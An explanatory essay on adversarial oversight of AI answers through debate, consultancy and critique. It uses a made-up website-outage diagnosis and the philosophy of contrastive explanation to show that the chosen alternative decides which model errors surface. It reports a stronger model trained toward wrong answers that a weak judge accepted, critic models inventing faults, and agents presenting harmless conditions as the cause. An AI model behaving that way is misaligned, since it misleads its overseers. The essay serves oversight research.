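# How the choice of alternative shapes which model errors debate and critique can find

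## Errors, alternatives and adversarial oversight

Adversarial oversight is a way to check an AI system's output. One system gives an answer, another argues against it, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, decides. The argument always sets the answer against an alternative. This may be the first system's second-ranked answer, a rival that the opponent picks, a wrong answer that an experimenter fixed in advance, or just the claim that the answer is false. Philosophers of explanation call the answer the fact and the alternative the foil. Some mistakes can be found only with certain foils.

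A company's website goes down at 01:00 local time, and an engineer asks a model what caused the outage. The model answers "database overload". Its runner-up, the answer it ranks second, is "network fault". The true cause, "expired certificate", is third on its list. The digital certificate that proves the server's identity to browsers expired at midnight universal time, which is 01:00 local time. The model got the cause wrong because it misread a timestamp in the server's log, which records a burst of failed database connections at 00:50. The model took this for local time, so the failures seemed to come ten minutes before the outage. But the log uses universal time, so the outage caused the failures, which came at 01:50 local time, fifty minutes after the site went down.

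Suppose two systems debate the two leading answers. The defender of "database overload" points to a long queue of unanswered queries. The defender of "network fault" replies that a broken link would make connections fail in the same way, and that the queue could have built up as a result. Both answers require the failures to have come before the outage. Neither system has a reason to point out the mistake about the clock, because doing so would refute its own answer as well as its opponent's. Neither mentions the certificate, because neither case depends on it. The argument may be good, and it may teach the judge about databases and networks, but a judge who has to choose between these two answers will be wrong either way.

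The case is made up, but its elements are common. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) had six language models diagnose faults in two microservice systems (applications built from many small services that call one another) and return three ranked hypotheses for each fault. Their list of sixteen typical reasoning failures includes drawing causal conclusions that contradict the order of events and settling on one hypothesis before considering others.

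### Who argues and who decides

The judge usually knows less than the systems under review. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how much a human supervisor can do unaided. A person can demonstrate some tasks. Others, such as a robot's backflip, a person cannot perform but can recognise when they go well. In harder cases, an answer has a flaw "too subtle for the human to detect", and the supervisor needs someone to point it out. An engineer reading a log without knowing which clock it uses is in this position, as is a weak model that has to grade a strong one. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used a weaker model's verdicts as the reward for training a stronger one (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback), to imitate a future in which each generation of AI supervises the training of the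 next. Without a critic, training pushed the stronger model towards wrong solutions that the judge accepted.

In consultancy, one system argues for an answer unopposed, and the judge may question it before deciding. Researchers use consultancy mainly as a baseline for debate, but Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is ordinarily in the same situation. Consultancy is a weak check because reading an argument one could not have produced does not settle whether its conclusion is true, and a model's explanation may not describe how it arrived at its answer. The engineer would get a fluent account of database overload, complete with the log entry at 00:50, and would learn about the clock only if they happened to ask. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which judges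 sided more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result.

Experimenters must also choose which answer the consultant defends. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) runs each question twice, once with the consultant defending the correct answer and once with it defending the incorrect one. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) instead let the system argue for the answer it came up with. They worry that a consultant told to defend an answer it would not have given is too easy a baseline for debate to beat.

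Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a zero-sum game in which two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements before a judge picks the winner. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The agents may open with the same answer, and an agent that changes its answer partway through loses, so the choice of opening answer matters a great deal. In many later experiments, the debaters don't choose their answers. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) give one debater a true statement about a scientific or technological development and the other a false one, and allow each three turns of up to 100 words. The judge therefore always sees the true statement, but an engineer who doesn't already know the truth can't arrange this.

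A critique states what is wrong with an answer and may or may not offer a better one. In the training runs of Kenton and colleagues, a model solves a mathematics problem, the same model in another role argues that the solution is incorrect, and the judge rules on the solution. Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree or disagree, and do not ask it for its own solution. Both groups call their procedure debate, although the only alternative to the answer is its denial, so exactly one of the two is true. A critic of the answer "database overload" could win by showing that the log runs on universal time, without mentioning certificates. It could also raise a minor objection about the query queue, or report a flaw that does not exist. Elasky and colleagues note that critiques written by models have helped people find faults in summaries and computer code, but that critics sometimes invent faults.

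### Five kinds of error

"The model got it wrong" covers several different situations, and an objection that exposes one may be useless against another. Keep the model's ranking as it was and vary the facts:

1. The runner-up is right. A network fault caused the outage.
2. The right answer was never put forward. The certificate had expired, and the judge hears only about the database and the network.
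3. Both answers share a false premise. Each assumes that the failed connections came before the outage, and they came after it.
4. The answer is right for a wrong reason. The database did give way, under a nightly backup that the model never looked at, and the model inferred the overload from the misread timestamp.
5. The question is mistaken. The website never went down; a faulty monitor raised the alarm.

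In the original story, the right answer is missing from the dispute and the two answers share a false premise. Either problem can occur without the other. Two answers may both be wrong for unrelated reasons, and two answers that share a false premise may include the true one by luck.

How often the runner-up is right, and how often the right answer is missing altogether, depends on the model and the task. Riddell and colleagues showed all the alerts at once to the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3, an open-weight model. In the easier system, it put the faulty component first for 36% of the faults and somewhere among its three hypotheses for 52%. So the right component was second or third in 16% of cases, where a comparison with a lower-ranked answer might have rescued it, and missing from the list in 48%. In the harder system, it was second or third in 15% of cases and missing in 78%.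 Such models are well behind the best of late 2026, and the rates would differ for stronger ones. A more lasting problem is that a runner-up may be there only because the format requires one. Riddell and colleagues noticed models adding second and third hypotheses to fill the three required places, and debating against such filler does little to test the first answer.

An answer can also miss the truth by being too vague. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built on reports of cloud incidents, describes a model that correctly found that file uploads were failing but blamed a generic "backend service, API, or database" issue. The actual cause was a configuration change in a load balancer, the component that spreads traffic across many servers. Automatic scoring still gave the answer high marks because it shared so many words with the reference text. Debaters could argue at length over whether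 the backend service or the database was to blame without ever mentioning the load balancer.

A shared premise is harder to notice because the ranking doesn't show it. The diagnoses "database overload" and "network fault" differ in everything except their shared assumption about the time. Riddell and colleagues found that mistakes about the order of events were in the most widespread group of failures, along with fabricated evidence, thin evidence and unsupported causal claims. A correct diagnosis was at least 45% less likely when a model had settled too early on one hypothesis. They did not examine whether the second hypothesis inherits the misreadings behind the first, but it may well do so when both come from the same pass over the same log.

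*Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest measurement of answers that are right for a wrong reason. It records the observations that would justify the diagnosis for each of 754 faults. GPT-5 named the right component and type of fault without having gathered those observations in 33.1% of cases on one test system and 29.4% on the other. The researchers then examined 100 such investigations by three models. In 73 the model had stopped at a telling error message without tracing it to its source, in 22 it had guessed while other causes were still possible, and in 5 it had found valid evidence that the benchmark did not list. Missing evidence is not quite the same as a false reason. A model that stops at the error message has left the investigation unfinished, whereas the model in the outage story believes something untrue about the clock. In both cases, though, the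 correct diagnosis is poor evidence that the next one will be correct. Some procedures ignore such errors by design. Kenton and colleagues tell their judge to rule on the final answer and not on the reasoning, so a critic that exposes a bad argument for a correct result ought to lose.

Questions that rest on a false premise deserve more attention than they usually get. *FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026) gave three AI agents 72 tickets reporting faults in emulated computer networks that were healthy. The agents named a fault in 24%, 16% and 11% of the runs that ended in an answer. In those false diagnoses, the agents had correctly disproved the symptom in the ticket but kept probing until they found a harmless condition to present as the cause. When the ticket was vague and contained no addresses or device names to check, the average share of false diagnoses rose to 47%.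 Tickets that blamed the wrong device in a network with a real fault did little damage by comparison, because the real fault left symptoms that contradicted the ticket. The researchers add that a benchmark in which something is always broken cannot distinguish an agent that checks the report from one that believes it.

The weakness also appears outside network repair. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, wrote questions that assumed claims about health, science and general knowledge, and found that models that reason step by step before replying did not challenge 26–42% of the false claims. A judge also cannot rely on the model to sound unsure when a question assumes something false. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested whether five models' confidence in their answers could be used to identify false assumptions in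 real Reddit questions, about a quarter of which contain one. The results ranged from chance to slightly above it. A model asked about an outage that never happened may therefore rank "database overload" over "network fault" as confidently as usual, and two debaters who defend those answers would both be accepting that there was an outage.

The choice of alternative determines which of these objections the opponent can raise, much as what philosophers call a question's contrast class determines which answers it admits. If the debate sets "network fault" against "database overload", the judge has the relatively easy task of comparing two definite explanations, but nobody examines what the explanations have in common. If the opponent can name its own alternative, it can raise the certificate, provided that it thinks of it and expects to win with it. If the opponent has to argue only that "database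 overload" is false, it can raise the clock, the certificate and the broken monitor, but the judge must then tell a sound objection from an invented one without a second answer to compare it with. Which of the five errors can each choice of alternative expose, and how much knowledge and effort does the judge need?

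## How a question fixes what counts as an answer

In a well-known story, a reporter asks the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton replies, "Because that's where the money is." According to the blog post *50 words for snow 6*, the philosopher Alan Garfinkel told the story with a priest in place of the reporter, which makes the misunderstanding clearer. The priest presumably wants to know why Sutton robs banks rather than earning an honest living, but Sutton takes the robbing for granted and explains why he robs banks rather than grocers. Sutton later denied giving that reply. In his memoirs he said he robbed banks because he loved the work and never felt more alive than inside a bank, which comes closer to answering the priest's question.

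Garfinkel calls the set of alternatives a questioner has in mind a contrast space. Turner, reviewing Garfinkel's *Forms of Explanation* (1981), illustrates this with Joe, who has a car accident. Someone who asks why may be comparing Joe with other equally drunk drivers, or comparing Joe, who has six children, with his bachelor neighbour. "He was drunk" and "the tyres lost their grip" do not compete, because they answer different questions. Garfinkel concludes that nobody can explain anything fully, since nobody can go through all the contrast spaces, and that where to stop is a choice of values. His example of a bad choice is an article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that recommended lobotomies for rioters. The article argued that because some people riot and others don't, the cause must lie in the individuals who do. Comparing residents of the same city with each other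 could not have revealed a cause that affected them all.

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatics of Explanation*, turns the idea into a theory. Take the question "Why did Adam eat the apple?" If the questioner wonders why Adam ate it instead of handing it back to Eve, "because he was hungry" is a good answer. It is a poor one if the questioner wonders why he ate the apple and not some other fruit. The words are the same both times, so something besides the words must determine the question. Van Fraassen gives a why-question three parts:

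- the topic, P<sub>k</sub>, which is the fact that needs explaining (Adam ate the apple);
- the contrast class, X = {P<sub>1</sub>, …, P<sub>k</sub>, …}, which is a set of alternatives that includes the topic (he ate the apple, he ate a pear, he ate a fig);
- the relevance relation, R, which settles what kind of reason will do.

The question is the triple ⟨P<sub>k</sub>, X, R⟩, and a direct answer has the form "P<sub>k</sub>, in contrast to the rest of X, because A", where A is a reason of the kind specified by the relevance relation R. R matters when the same wording can be used to ask for either a mechanism or a purpose. For example, "Why does blood circulate?" can be answered with "because the heart pumps it" or "to bring oxygen to the tissues".

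A why-question presupposes that its topic is true, that the other members of the contrast class are false, and that some reason of the right kind is true. Van Fraassen distinguishes a question whose presuppositions are true from one that "arises". A question arises when what people already accept implies that the topic is true and its alternatives are false, and does not rule out a reason of the right kind. If an engineer trusts a faulty monitor and wrongly accepts that a website went down, the question "Why did it go down?" arises for that engineer, but every direct answer to it is false.

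Context also determines which of many causes we call "the cause". Van Fraassen uses the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson's example of a fatal road accident. A physician attributes the death to multiple haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a defective brake and a town planner to tall shrubbery at the turning. Van Fraassen denies that these explanations can simply be added together. The planner holds the brakes fixed and means that the accident need not have happened with different shrubbery, while the carriage-builder holds the shrubbery fixed and varies the brakes.

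### What the fact and the foil have in common

Peter Lipton drew his Difference Condition from such cases. It requires an explanation of why P happened rather than Q to cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the case where Q failed to happen. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton models this on John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares a case where an effect occurs with a similar case where it doesn't, and looks for the cause among the remaining differences. His standard example is paresis, a late complication of syphilis that only some untreated patients develop. If Smith had syphilis and Jones did not, the syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones got paresis. It doesn't explain this if both men had syphilis, although it is still a cause of Smith's paresis.

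If a cause is present both where P happened and where Q did not, it has a counterpart and the condition fails. The cause therefore cannot explain why P happened rather than Q, however much it contributed to P.

For the model that blamed the database for the outage, the fact is now the model's choice of answer, and the foil is another answer it could have given. It may have answered "database overload" rather than "network fault" because it took the queue of unanswered queries as a sign of trouble in the database. The misread timestamp cannot explain that choice, because it supports both answers equally. But it does explain why the model answered "database overload" rather than "expired certificate". A certificate that expired at 01:00 could not have caused failures at 00:50, so the misreading favours the database over the certificate. The model made the same mistake in both comparisons, but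 the mistake explains the choice only when it favours the model's answer over the foil.

Lipton points out that a contrast holds every similarity fixed, including those the questioner does not know about. He counts this as an advantage because it lets people ask a precise question about a history they only partly know. But it is a hazard for someone looking for mistakes. An engineer who compares two diagnoses has no list of what they share, and so can miss an error common to both.

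One rival to Lipton's rule is David Lewis's, which requires only that we cite a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q, had Q happened. Lewis explained that he went to Monash rather than Oxford in 1979 because Monash invited him. Lipton supposes that Oxford had invited him too. The Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test, since it would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford, but it would not explain his choice. Lipton's rule excludes it because the Oxford invitation is its counterpart.

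Lipton admits that his account works smoothly only when there are two actual cases to compare, such as two patients. It is harder to apply to the question of why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, because there is only one thermometer and one change of temperature. A model that reads one log and prefers one answer to another is more like the thermometer than the patients, so we have to compare the considerations that support each answer. Lipton also leaves open exactly what makes something a counterpart and what to say when several differences conflict.

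Some foils contrast two properties of one thing, as in "the mercury rose rather than fell." Others contrast objects, as in "there was a famine in India rather than in other countries," or times, as in "there was a famine this year rather than in other years." In Lipton's discussion, the drought explains why the famine came this year, and the government's failure to store food explains why it struck India and not other countries that also had a drought.

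An engineer can ask why the website went down rather than slowing to a crawl, why it went down at 01:00 rather than the night before, and why it went down rather than the company's other website. Suppose the other website runs on the same database and network, and stayed up. Then neither database overload nor a network fault can by itself explain why only one website failed, so the engineer has a reason to look for something that belongs to one website alone, such as its certificate. The timing also points to the certificate, which expired at 01:00. Comparing the two websites may therefore expose an error that the engineer would miss by comparing only the two leading diagnoses.

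Lipton argues for naming a particular foil because asking why something happened rather than not is too vague. Johnson might have lost a race in many ways, each requiring different earlier events. Most of these possibilities become irrelevant if the question is why Johnson won rather than Christie. Similarly, a driver whose car belches black smoke may gain little from a complete list of the causes, since many of them also keep the engine running. The driver will learn more by asking why the car is smoking rather than running normally. A critic that only has to show that "database overload" is false has a similarly vague task, and its success doesn't help the judge decide which of the many ways of being wrong to investigate.

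### Three questions about one outage

The alternatives a judge chooses between are possible answers to a question. Van Fraassen starts from C. L. Hamblin's 1958 thesis that a question is identifiable through its answers, so knowing what somebody is asking means knowing which statements would answer it. Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof later developed a stricter version, in which a question divides the ways the world might be into non-overlapping compartments, one for each complete answer. Answering the question means saying which compartment the actual world is in. Shaheen (2010), in *Relevance-Based Partition Semantics for Why-Questions*, argues that this treatment can be extended to why-questions.

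Following the logician Nuel Belnap, van Fraassen defines a presupposition of a question as anything that every direct answer to it implies. If there are finitely many direct answers, the basic presupposition is that at least one of them is true. A reply that denies a presupposition is a correction. For example, "Did you wear the black hat yesterday or the white one?" presupposes that you wore one of them, so "Neither" is a correction.

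The engineer's question can take three forms. For simplicity, assume that the outage, if there was one, had a single cause.

| Question | Direct answers | Presupposition | True reply if the certificate had expired | True reply if the website never went down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did database overload take the website down? | Yes; no | None beyond "yes or no" | No | No |
| Did database overload or a network fault take it down? | Database overload; network fault | One of the two did | Neither | Neither |
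| What took it down? | Every cause within range | Something did | An expired certificate | Nothing did |

"Neither" and "Nothing did" are corrections. A yes/no question doesn't need one, because its answers are a claim and its complement, one of which is always true, unless the wording assumes something more. "Did database overload cause the outage?" assumes that there was an outage, and a plain "no" doesn't challenge that assumption. Context also limits the answers to an open question. "Which one do you want?", asked over a basket of apples, covers only those apples. "What took the website down?", asked in a meeting of database administrators, may cover only things that go wrong with databases.

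Answering "no" is safe but gives little information. Van Fraassen says that one question contains another if every complete answer to the first also answers the second. The open question contains the yes/no question, since anyone who learns that an expired certificate took the website down also learns that database overload did not. The reverse is not true, because "no" leaves all the other causes possible. The true answer to the open question, "an expired certificate", does not decide between database and network, but shows that the choice was a bad one because neither option was the cause.

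### What a debater may usefully say

The linguist Craige Roberts extended this way of thinking from single questions to whole conversations. In her 1996 account, the people in a conversation are always trying to settle a question, called the question under discussion. A remark is relevant if it at least partly answers that question, and a further question is relevant if answering it would help settle the first. Debaters seldom rule out an answer with a single remark, so it makes sense here to count a remark as relevant if it makes an answer more or less likely.

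If the question is whether database overload took the website down, the remark "The log runs on universal time" is relevant because it removes the main evidence for "yes". The expired certificate and the faulty monitor are also relevant because each supports "no". If the question is what took the website down, the certificate is a direct answer, the remark about the log is a reason to reject two other answers, and the faulty monitor corrects the question's assumption that the website went down. If the question is whether the database or the network was to blame, the remark about the log is evidence against both answers, and the certificate and the monitor do not answer the question. They are still worth mentioning as corrections, but a judge who must choose one of the two answers cannot record a correction.

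A choice between two answers also makes refutation too powerful. If someone knows that you wore either the black hat or the white one, and you say "I did not wear the white one", they conclude that you wore the black. Van Fraassen calls such a reply relatively complete, since it yields a direct answer once the presupposition is added. The defender of "database overload" can therefore win by discrediting the network fault. The argument may be sound, but a judge who combines it with the false presupposition that one of the two was to blame will reach a false conclusion. Van Fraassen later warned of a similar problem with choosing the best explanation from a "bad lot".

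Van Fraassen gives a numerical example of how an answer can gain on its competitors while becoming less likely. Ten possibilities each have a probability of 0.099, and 990 others share the remaining 0.01. New information lowers one of the ten to 0.09 and spreads the rest evenly over the other 999, at about 0.001 each. That one possibility is now far more probable than any other, although it is less probable than before. He uses the example to show how a good explanation can make the thing it explains less likely, but the arithmetic also applies to rival diagnoses. Suppose the engineer gives database overload and a network fault a probability of 40% each and leaves 20% for everything else. New evidence then lowers the database to 9% and the network to 1%. A judge who considers only these two will see the odds move from even to nine to one and will be 90% confident that the database is at fault,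 when the probability is only 9%.

### Does every explanation need a foil?

Some philosophers think we don't need to talk about contrasts. Dennis Temple proposed in 1988 that "Why P rather than Q?" means "Why P and not Q?" The university notes *Some Reduction Theorems on "Why?" Questions* present this as an attractive view because the two questions seem synonymous, and extend it to larger contrast classes by adding the denial of every other member. If Temple is right, the foil adds a second fact to be explained and has no special power to hold things fixed.

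The trouble appears when P and Q cannot both be true. Then P already implies that Q is false, so "P and not Q" is equivalent to P, and the foil disappears from the question. But the choice of foil still matters. Lipton supposes that Johnson wins a race at high altitude. If Johnson and Williams both run especially well in thin air and Christie does not, the altitude may explain why Johnson won rather than Christie, but not why Johnson won rather than Williams. If both questions meant only "Why did Johnson win?", any answer to one would also answer the other. It doesn't help to explain P and then show that P prevented Q either, since Smith's paresis did not prevent Jones from getting it.

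Shan's *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation* reviews attempts to reduce contrastive explanations to non-contrastive ones and finds Christopher Hitchcock's the most promising. On Hitchcock's view, explaining why P rather than Q means explaining why P, given that either P or Q is true. This suits a debate between two named answers fairly well, because such a debate presupposes that one of them is true. In the example above, the judge's 90% confidence in the database is conditional on the same assumption. Shan doubts, though, that an explanation with such a background assumption has stopped being contrastive.

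The opposite claim, that all explanation is contrastive, is no more secure. Paul Markwick objects that one may want to know why a copper sample burned with a green flame without wondering why the flame was not red. A defender can always add the contrast "rather than not green", but Shan finds this unsatisfactory, and Michael Strevens argues that adding it changes the question, because explaining why P happened does not require a separate explanation of why its negation didn't. Lipton's side replies that people explain only aspects of events, such as why the leaves turn yellow in November rather than in January, or yellow rather than blue. Victor Gijsbers tries to reconcile the two camps by treating a contrastive explanation as part of a complete one that would cover all the possible contrasts, though he concedes that nobody ever gives the complete one. Shan considers the dispute unresolved.

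Whether every explanation needs a foil matters little for adversarial oversight, because the rules of a debate between two answers supply one. Turner's worry about Garfinkel matters more in practice. If every explanation is relative to a contrast space, Turner worries that any explanation, however daft, will work in some space. Garfinkel answers that only some contrasts pick out stable causal relations. That is a reason to prefer those contrasts, but it does not stop a debater from choosing a contrast that makes a weak answer look strong.

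### Guessing an unstated foil

People rarely state the foil when they ask why something happened, so whoever answers has to guess it. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, studied how people make this guess. They wrote five short scenarios, each in three versions, and recruited 200 people in the United States. In one scenario, Sally opens a window and somebody asks why. The question might mean why Sally rather than Frank opened it, why she opened it instead of leaving it shut, or why she opened it instead of turning on the air conditioning. The versions differ in details such as who wants cooler air and whether the window or the air conditioning works better.

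About a quarter of the participants chose the meaning they thought the questioner had in mind. The others were split into three groups and chose among the corresponding events. One group chose what could happen next, before learning what Sally did. Another chose what was closest to what she did, and the third chose what could have happened instead. Across the 45 combinations of vignette and option, the share of people who picked a foil as the intended meaning correlated at .82 with the share who thought it could have happened instead. The correlation was .62 with closeness and .58 with expectations beforehand. Besch and Gerstenberg explain why hindsight did better using a version in which only Frank wants cooler air and the air conditioning works better than the window. Before anyone acts, several things could happen. Once Sally has opened the window, it seems likely that she was hot too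 or wanted to do Frank a favour, and the puzzle is why she didn't use the air conditioning.

The three judgements overlap a good deal. Expectations beforehand and in hindsight correlated at .86, though hindsight remained by far the best predictor in a combined analysis. The participants also chose from ready-made lists, so the study shows how people select a foil from given options but not which foils they would come up with unaided.

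Besch and Gerstenberg then gave the vignettes to four language models, the newest of which, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, has since been superseded. They sampled fifty responses for each vignette in each condition. Llama-3.1-70B's most frequent choice of foil matched that of the human participants in 12 of the 15 vignettes, GPT-5.2's in 10, and those of two smaller models in 6 and 5. People's judgements of what else could have happened accounted for 67% of the variation in their choice of foil. The models' own judgements accounted for 37% for GPT-5.2, 31% for Llama, and 16% and 3% for the smaller models. In a second analysis of individual choices, none of the three kinds of judgement predicted any model's foils better than a uniform guess. The models sometimes picked the same foil as people, but their choices did not follow reliably from their judgements of what could have happened.

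Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that people who ask chatbots why-questions may need to state the foil (the alternative they have in mind). They also think that explainers may favour foils that let them give a coherent explanation, though their experiment did not test this. If models do this too, an engineer who asks why the website went down, meaning tonight rather than last night, may get a fluent explanation of why it crashed rather than slowed down.

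## What a contrast reveals and hides inside a model

A model's written explanation may misdescribe how the model reached its answer, whichever alternative the explanation compares that answer with. Researchers who can read the model's internal values can instead measure what raised one answer's score above another's, but the result depends on which second answer they choose.

### How shared support cancels out

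A neural network processes its input in layers, each of which produces a list of numbers. Let h be the list that enters the final layer. For each possible answer P, the final layer stores a list of weights, w<sub>P</sub>, as long as h. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives the answer's logit, or raw score, written w<sub>P</sub>·h. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total.

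The model prefers P to Q when P has the higher logit, so what counts is the gap between them:

w<sub>P</sub>·h − w<sub>Q</sub>·h = (w<sub>P</sub> − w<sub>Q</sub>)·h

Suppose h is a sum of parts, each from one feature of the input. A part v adds w<sub>P</sub>·v to the score of P and w<sub>Q</sub>·v to the score of Q. If these amounts are equal, however large, v adds nothing to the gap between the scores. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, call such parts "contrastively irrelevant". Lipton's Difference Condition likewise rules out causes common to fact and foil.

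We can assign invented scores to the three diagnoses of the website outage. The model has misread the timestamp, and its scores also depend on which service failed and on an error code in the log.

| Feature | Database overload | Network fault | Expired certificate | Overload minus network | Overload minus certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread timestamp | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Affected service | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
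| Error code | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | −2 |
| Total | 7 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 2 |

The model chose database overload over its runner-up, network, because of the affected service. That explanation is correct but doesn't help find the mistake, because the timestamp contributes 0 to this comparison and 4 to the one between database and certificate. Without the timestamp, the totals for database, network and certificate become 3, 2 and 5, so the model chooses the certificate. The certificate's probability rises from 9% to 84%, while the odds of database against network stay at 2.7 to 1.

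The score for database overload, read without a foil, is not enough to tell whether the timestamp affects the model's probabilities. The timestamp supplies 4 of the 7 points, but softmax depends only on the gaps between scores, so a feature that added 4 points to every answer would look just as important and change no probability. Checking whether the timestamp is such a feature requires looking at a third answer.

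Using the complement as the foil reveals the timestamp's effect here. The log odds that the model gives to database overload, against everything else, are 0.7 with the timestamp and −2.0 without it. The timestamp therefore raises the log odds by 2.7, but only because "everything else" includes the certificate. If the model could answer only "database overload" or "network fault", the complement would be the runner-up and the timestamp would again contribute nothing.

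Real networks have no such table. Features interact in the earlier layers, so there is no single correct way to divide a score among them, and each method below estimates a division. Language models also score tokens (words or pieces of words) one at a time, so a researcher comparing two diagnoses usually compares the tokens where they first differ.

### Projection, gradients and erasure

Jacovi and colleagues built their method on the formula for the gap. They take the direction u = w<sub>P</sub> − w<sub>Q</sub>, keep the component of h along u, and throw away the rest, which supports both answers equally. To test a feature, they remove it and record how much P's share of the combined probability of P and Q falls. In the outage example, removing the timestamp leaves the database's share against the network at 73%, but cuts its share against the certificate from 88% to 12%.

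They tried this on RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, which they had trained to infer people's professions from short biographies. Biographies of paralegals and attorneys resemble each other, but only 9% of the paralegals in the data are men, against 62% of the attorneys. When the researchers masked names and pronouns, the share of "paralegal" against "attorney" fell by 10.5 percentage points on average, while its share against "surgeon" fell by only 0.03 points. An auditor looking for gender bias by asking why the model had said paralegal rather than surgeon would have found almost none.

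The same classifier provides some evidence that close alternatives hide a lot. Jacovi and colleagues kept only the component of h that separates two professions and measured how much the model's predictions changed, using a symmetrised Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are). For predictions of "paralegal", the change was 4.68 when the foil was "attorney" and 0.78 when it was "surgeon". Much of what led the model to predict "paralegal" evidently also supported "attorney", so that comparison left it out.

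In a second task, the model decided whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Models often treat shared words as a sign of entailment. Removing the information about shared words lowered entailment's share by 0.433 against "neutral" but by only 0.006 against "contradiction". These tests can miss a feature that the model used in earlier layers, because the removal method erases only what a linear classifier could detect in the last layer.

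To study the model's mistakes, Jacovi and colleagues used the wrong prediction as the fact and the correct label as the foil, which they could do because they had the correct labels. In the outage example, the foil would be the certificate, and comparing against it exposes the timestamp. Jacovi and colleagues also noticed that an explanation without a stated foil usually highlighted the same words as one of the explanations with a foil, so leaving the foil out may only hide which foil the method is using.

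A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, and grammar rules out most of them. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) found that explanation methods with no alternative to compare against tend to give the most weight to the word just before the prediction. When GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking", such a method highlights "from", which explains why a verb ending in "-ing" comes next. A contrastive explanation highlights "dog" when the alternative is "crying" and "stop" when the alternative is "walking".

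Yin and Neubig adapted three standard methods. Two use the gradient, which is the rate at which an output changes as one nudges the numbers that represent an input token. They take the gradient of the gap between two tokens instead of the gradient of one token's score. The third method, erasure, deletes an input token and compares the effects on the two scores:

(score of P with the token − score of P without it) − (score of Q with the token − score of Q without it)

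For the misread timestamp, this comes to (7 − 3) − (6 − 2) = 0 when the foil is the runner-up and (7 − 3) − (5 − 5) = 4 when the foil is the certificate.

Yin and Neubig tested their method on pairs of sentences in which grammar dictates which word should matter. In "Katherine can't help herself", the name decides between "herself" and "himself". When plain erasure ranked words by their importance to GPT-2's prediction, a reader working down the list would pass an average of 0.56 wrong words before reaching the right one. With a foil such as "himself", the average fell to 0.09. But a foil sometimes made the ranking worse. For pairs such as "that grocery store" and "that grocery stores", it raised one gradient method's average from 0.04 wrong words to 1.56. In this set, the deciding word is on average right next to the predicted word, a position the plain method already tends to rank highly.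 A foil generally helped more when the deciding word was farther away.

In their last experiment, they explained GPT-2's choice of common words against 10,000 foils each and grouped the foils by the evidence involved. For the word "black", other colours fell into one group and nationalities into another. Foils from one group will mostly reveal the same evidence, so an auditor will learn more from a second foil if it comes from a different group.

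### Contrasts on real failures

GPT-2 and RoBERTa are old models, and short grammatical sentences are an easy test. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to mistakes that small Qwen3 models made on four ordinary benchmarks, which cover instruction following, mathematics, programming and long tasks with tools. They find the first wrong token in the model's output and pair it with a token that would have corrected the output. They then trace the difference between the two tokens' scores back through the layers to the input, using layer-wise relevance propagation, which splits a score into contributions at each step.

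One prompt asked for a Japanese travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without any commas. The 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma. When the comma was contrasted with "and", the word "commas" in the instructions had little effect in the small model, but in the 4-billion-parameter version it clearly favored "and" over the comma. A plain gradient had highlighted "Japan" and "Shakespearean" instead. Giving too little weight to something relevant was the most common pattern on all four benchmarks.

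The tracing also identified words that affected the model's choice. Tan and colleagues masked the highest-ranked words in 60 failures, and masking an average of 1.7 words was enough to turn the model away from its error every time. The gradient method needed an average of 3.7 words and did not always succeed. Mathematical errors were harder to explain, and in a substantial fraction of them neither the words of the prompt nor the paths between layers explained the choice. For example, one model calculated 1.0175 to the power of 20 as far as 1.4 and then ranked the digit 0 above the correct 1, which the analysis did not explain.

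The main obstacle was finding a suitable foil. Tan and colleagues accepted only a token that would actually have led the model to a correct result, and they could not find one for 37% of the failures in programming, 38% in mathematics, 67% in instruction following and 68% in tool-use tasks. They knew what a correct result looked like and could ask stronger models for suggestions, but someone checking an answer whose correctness is unknown has neither advantage.

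Tan and colleagues tested whether the strict rule was necessary by trying three other foils for each of 12 failures. On average, 7.5 of the ten most influential words stayed the same. This is somewhat reassuring, but the sample is small and every case in it already had a good foil. They also write that a contrast removes "shared, failure-irrelevant computation". That is fair when the foil is correct, since whatever supports the right and wrong answers equally cannot explain why the model chose the wrong one. But it is false when the foil is also wrong, as with the misread timestamp, which is shared by the two leading diagnoses and caused the failure.

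### Comparing groups before single answers

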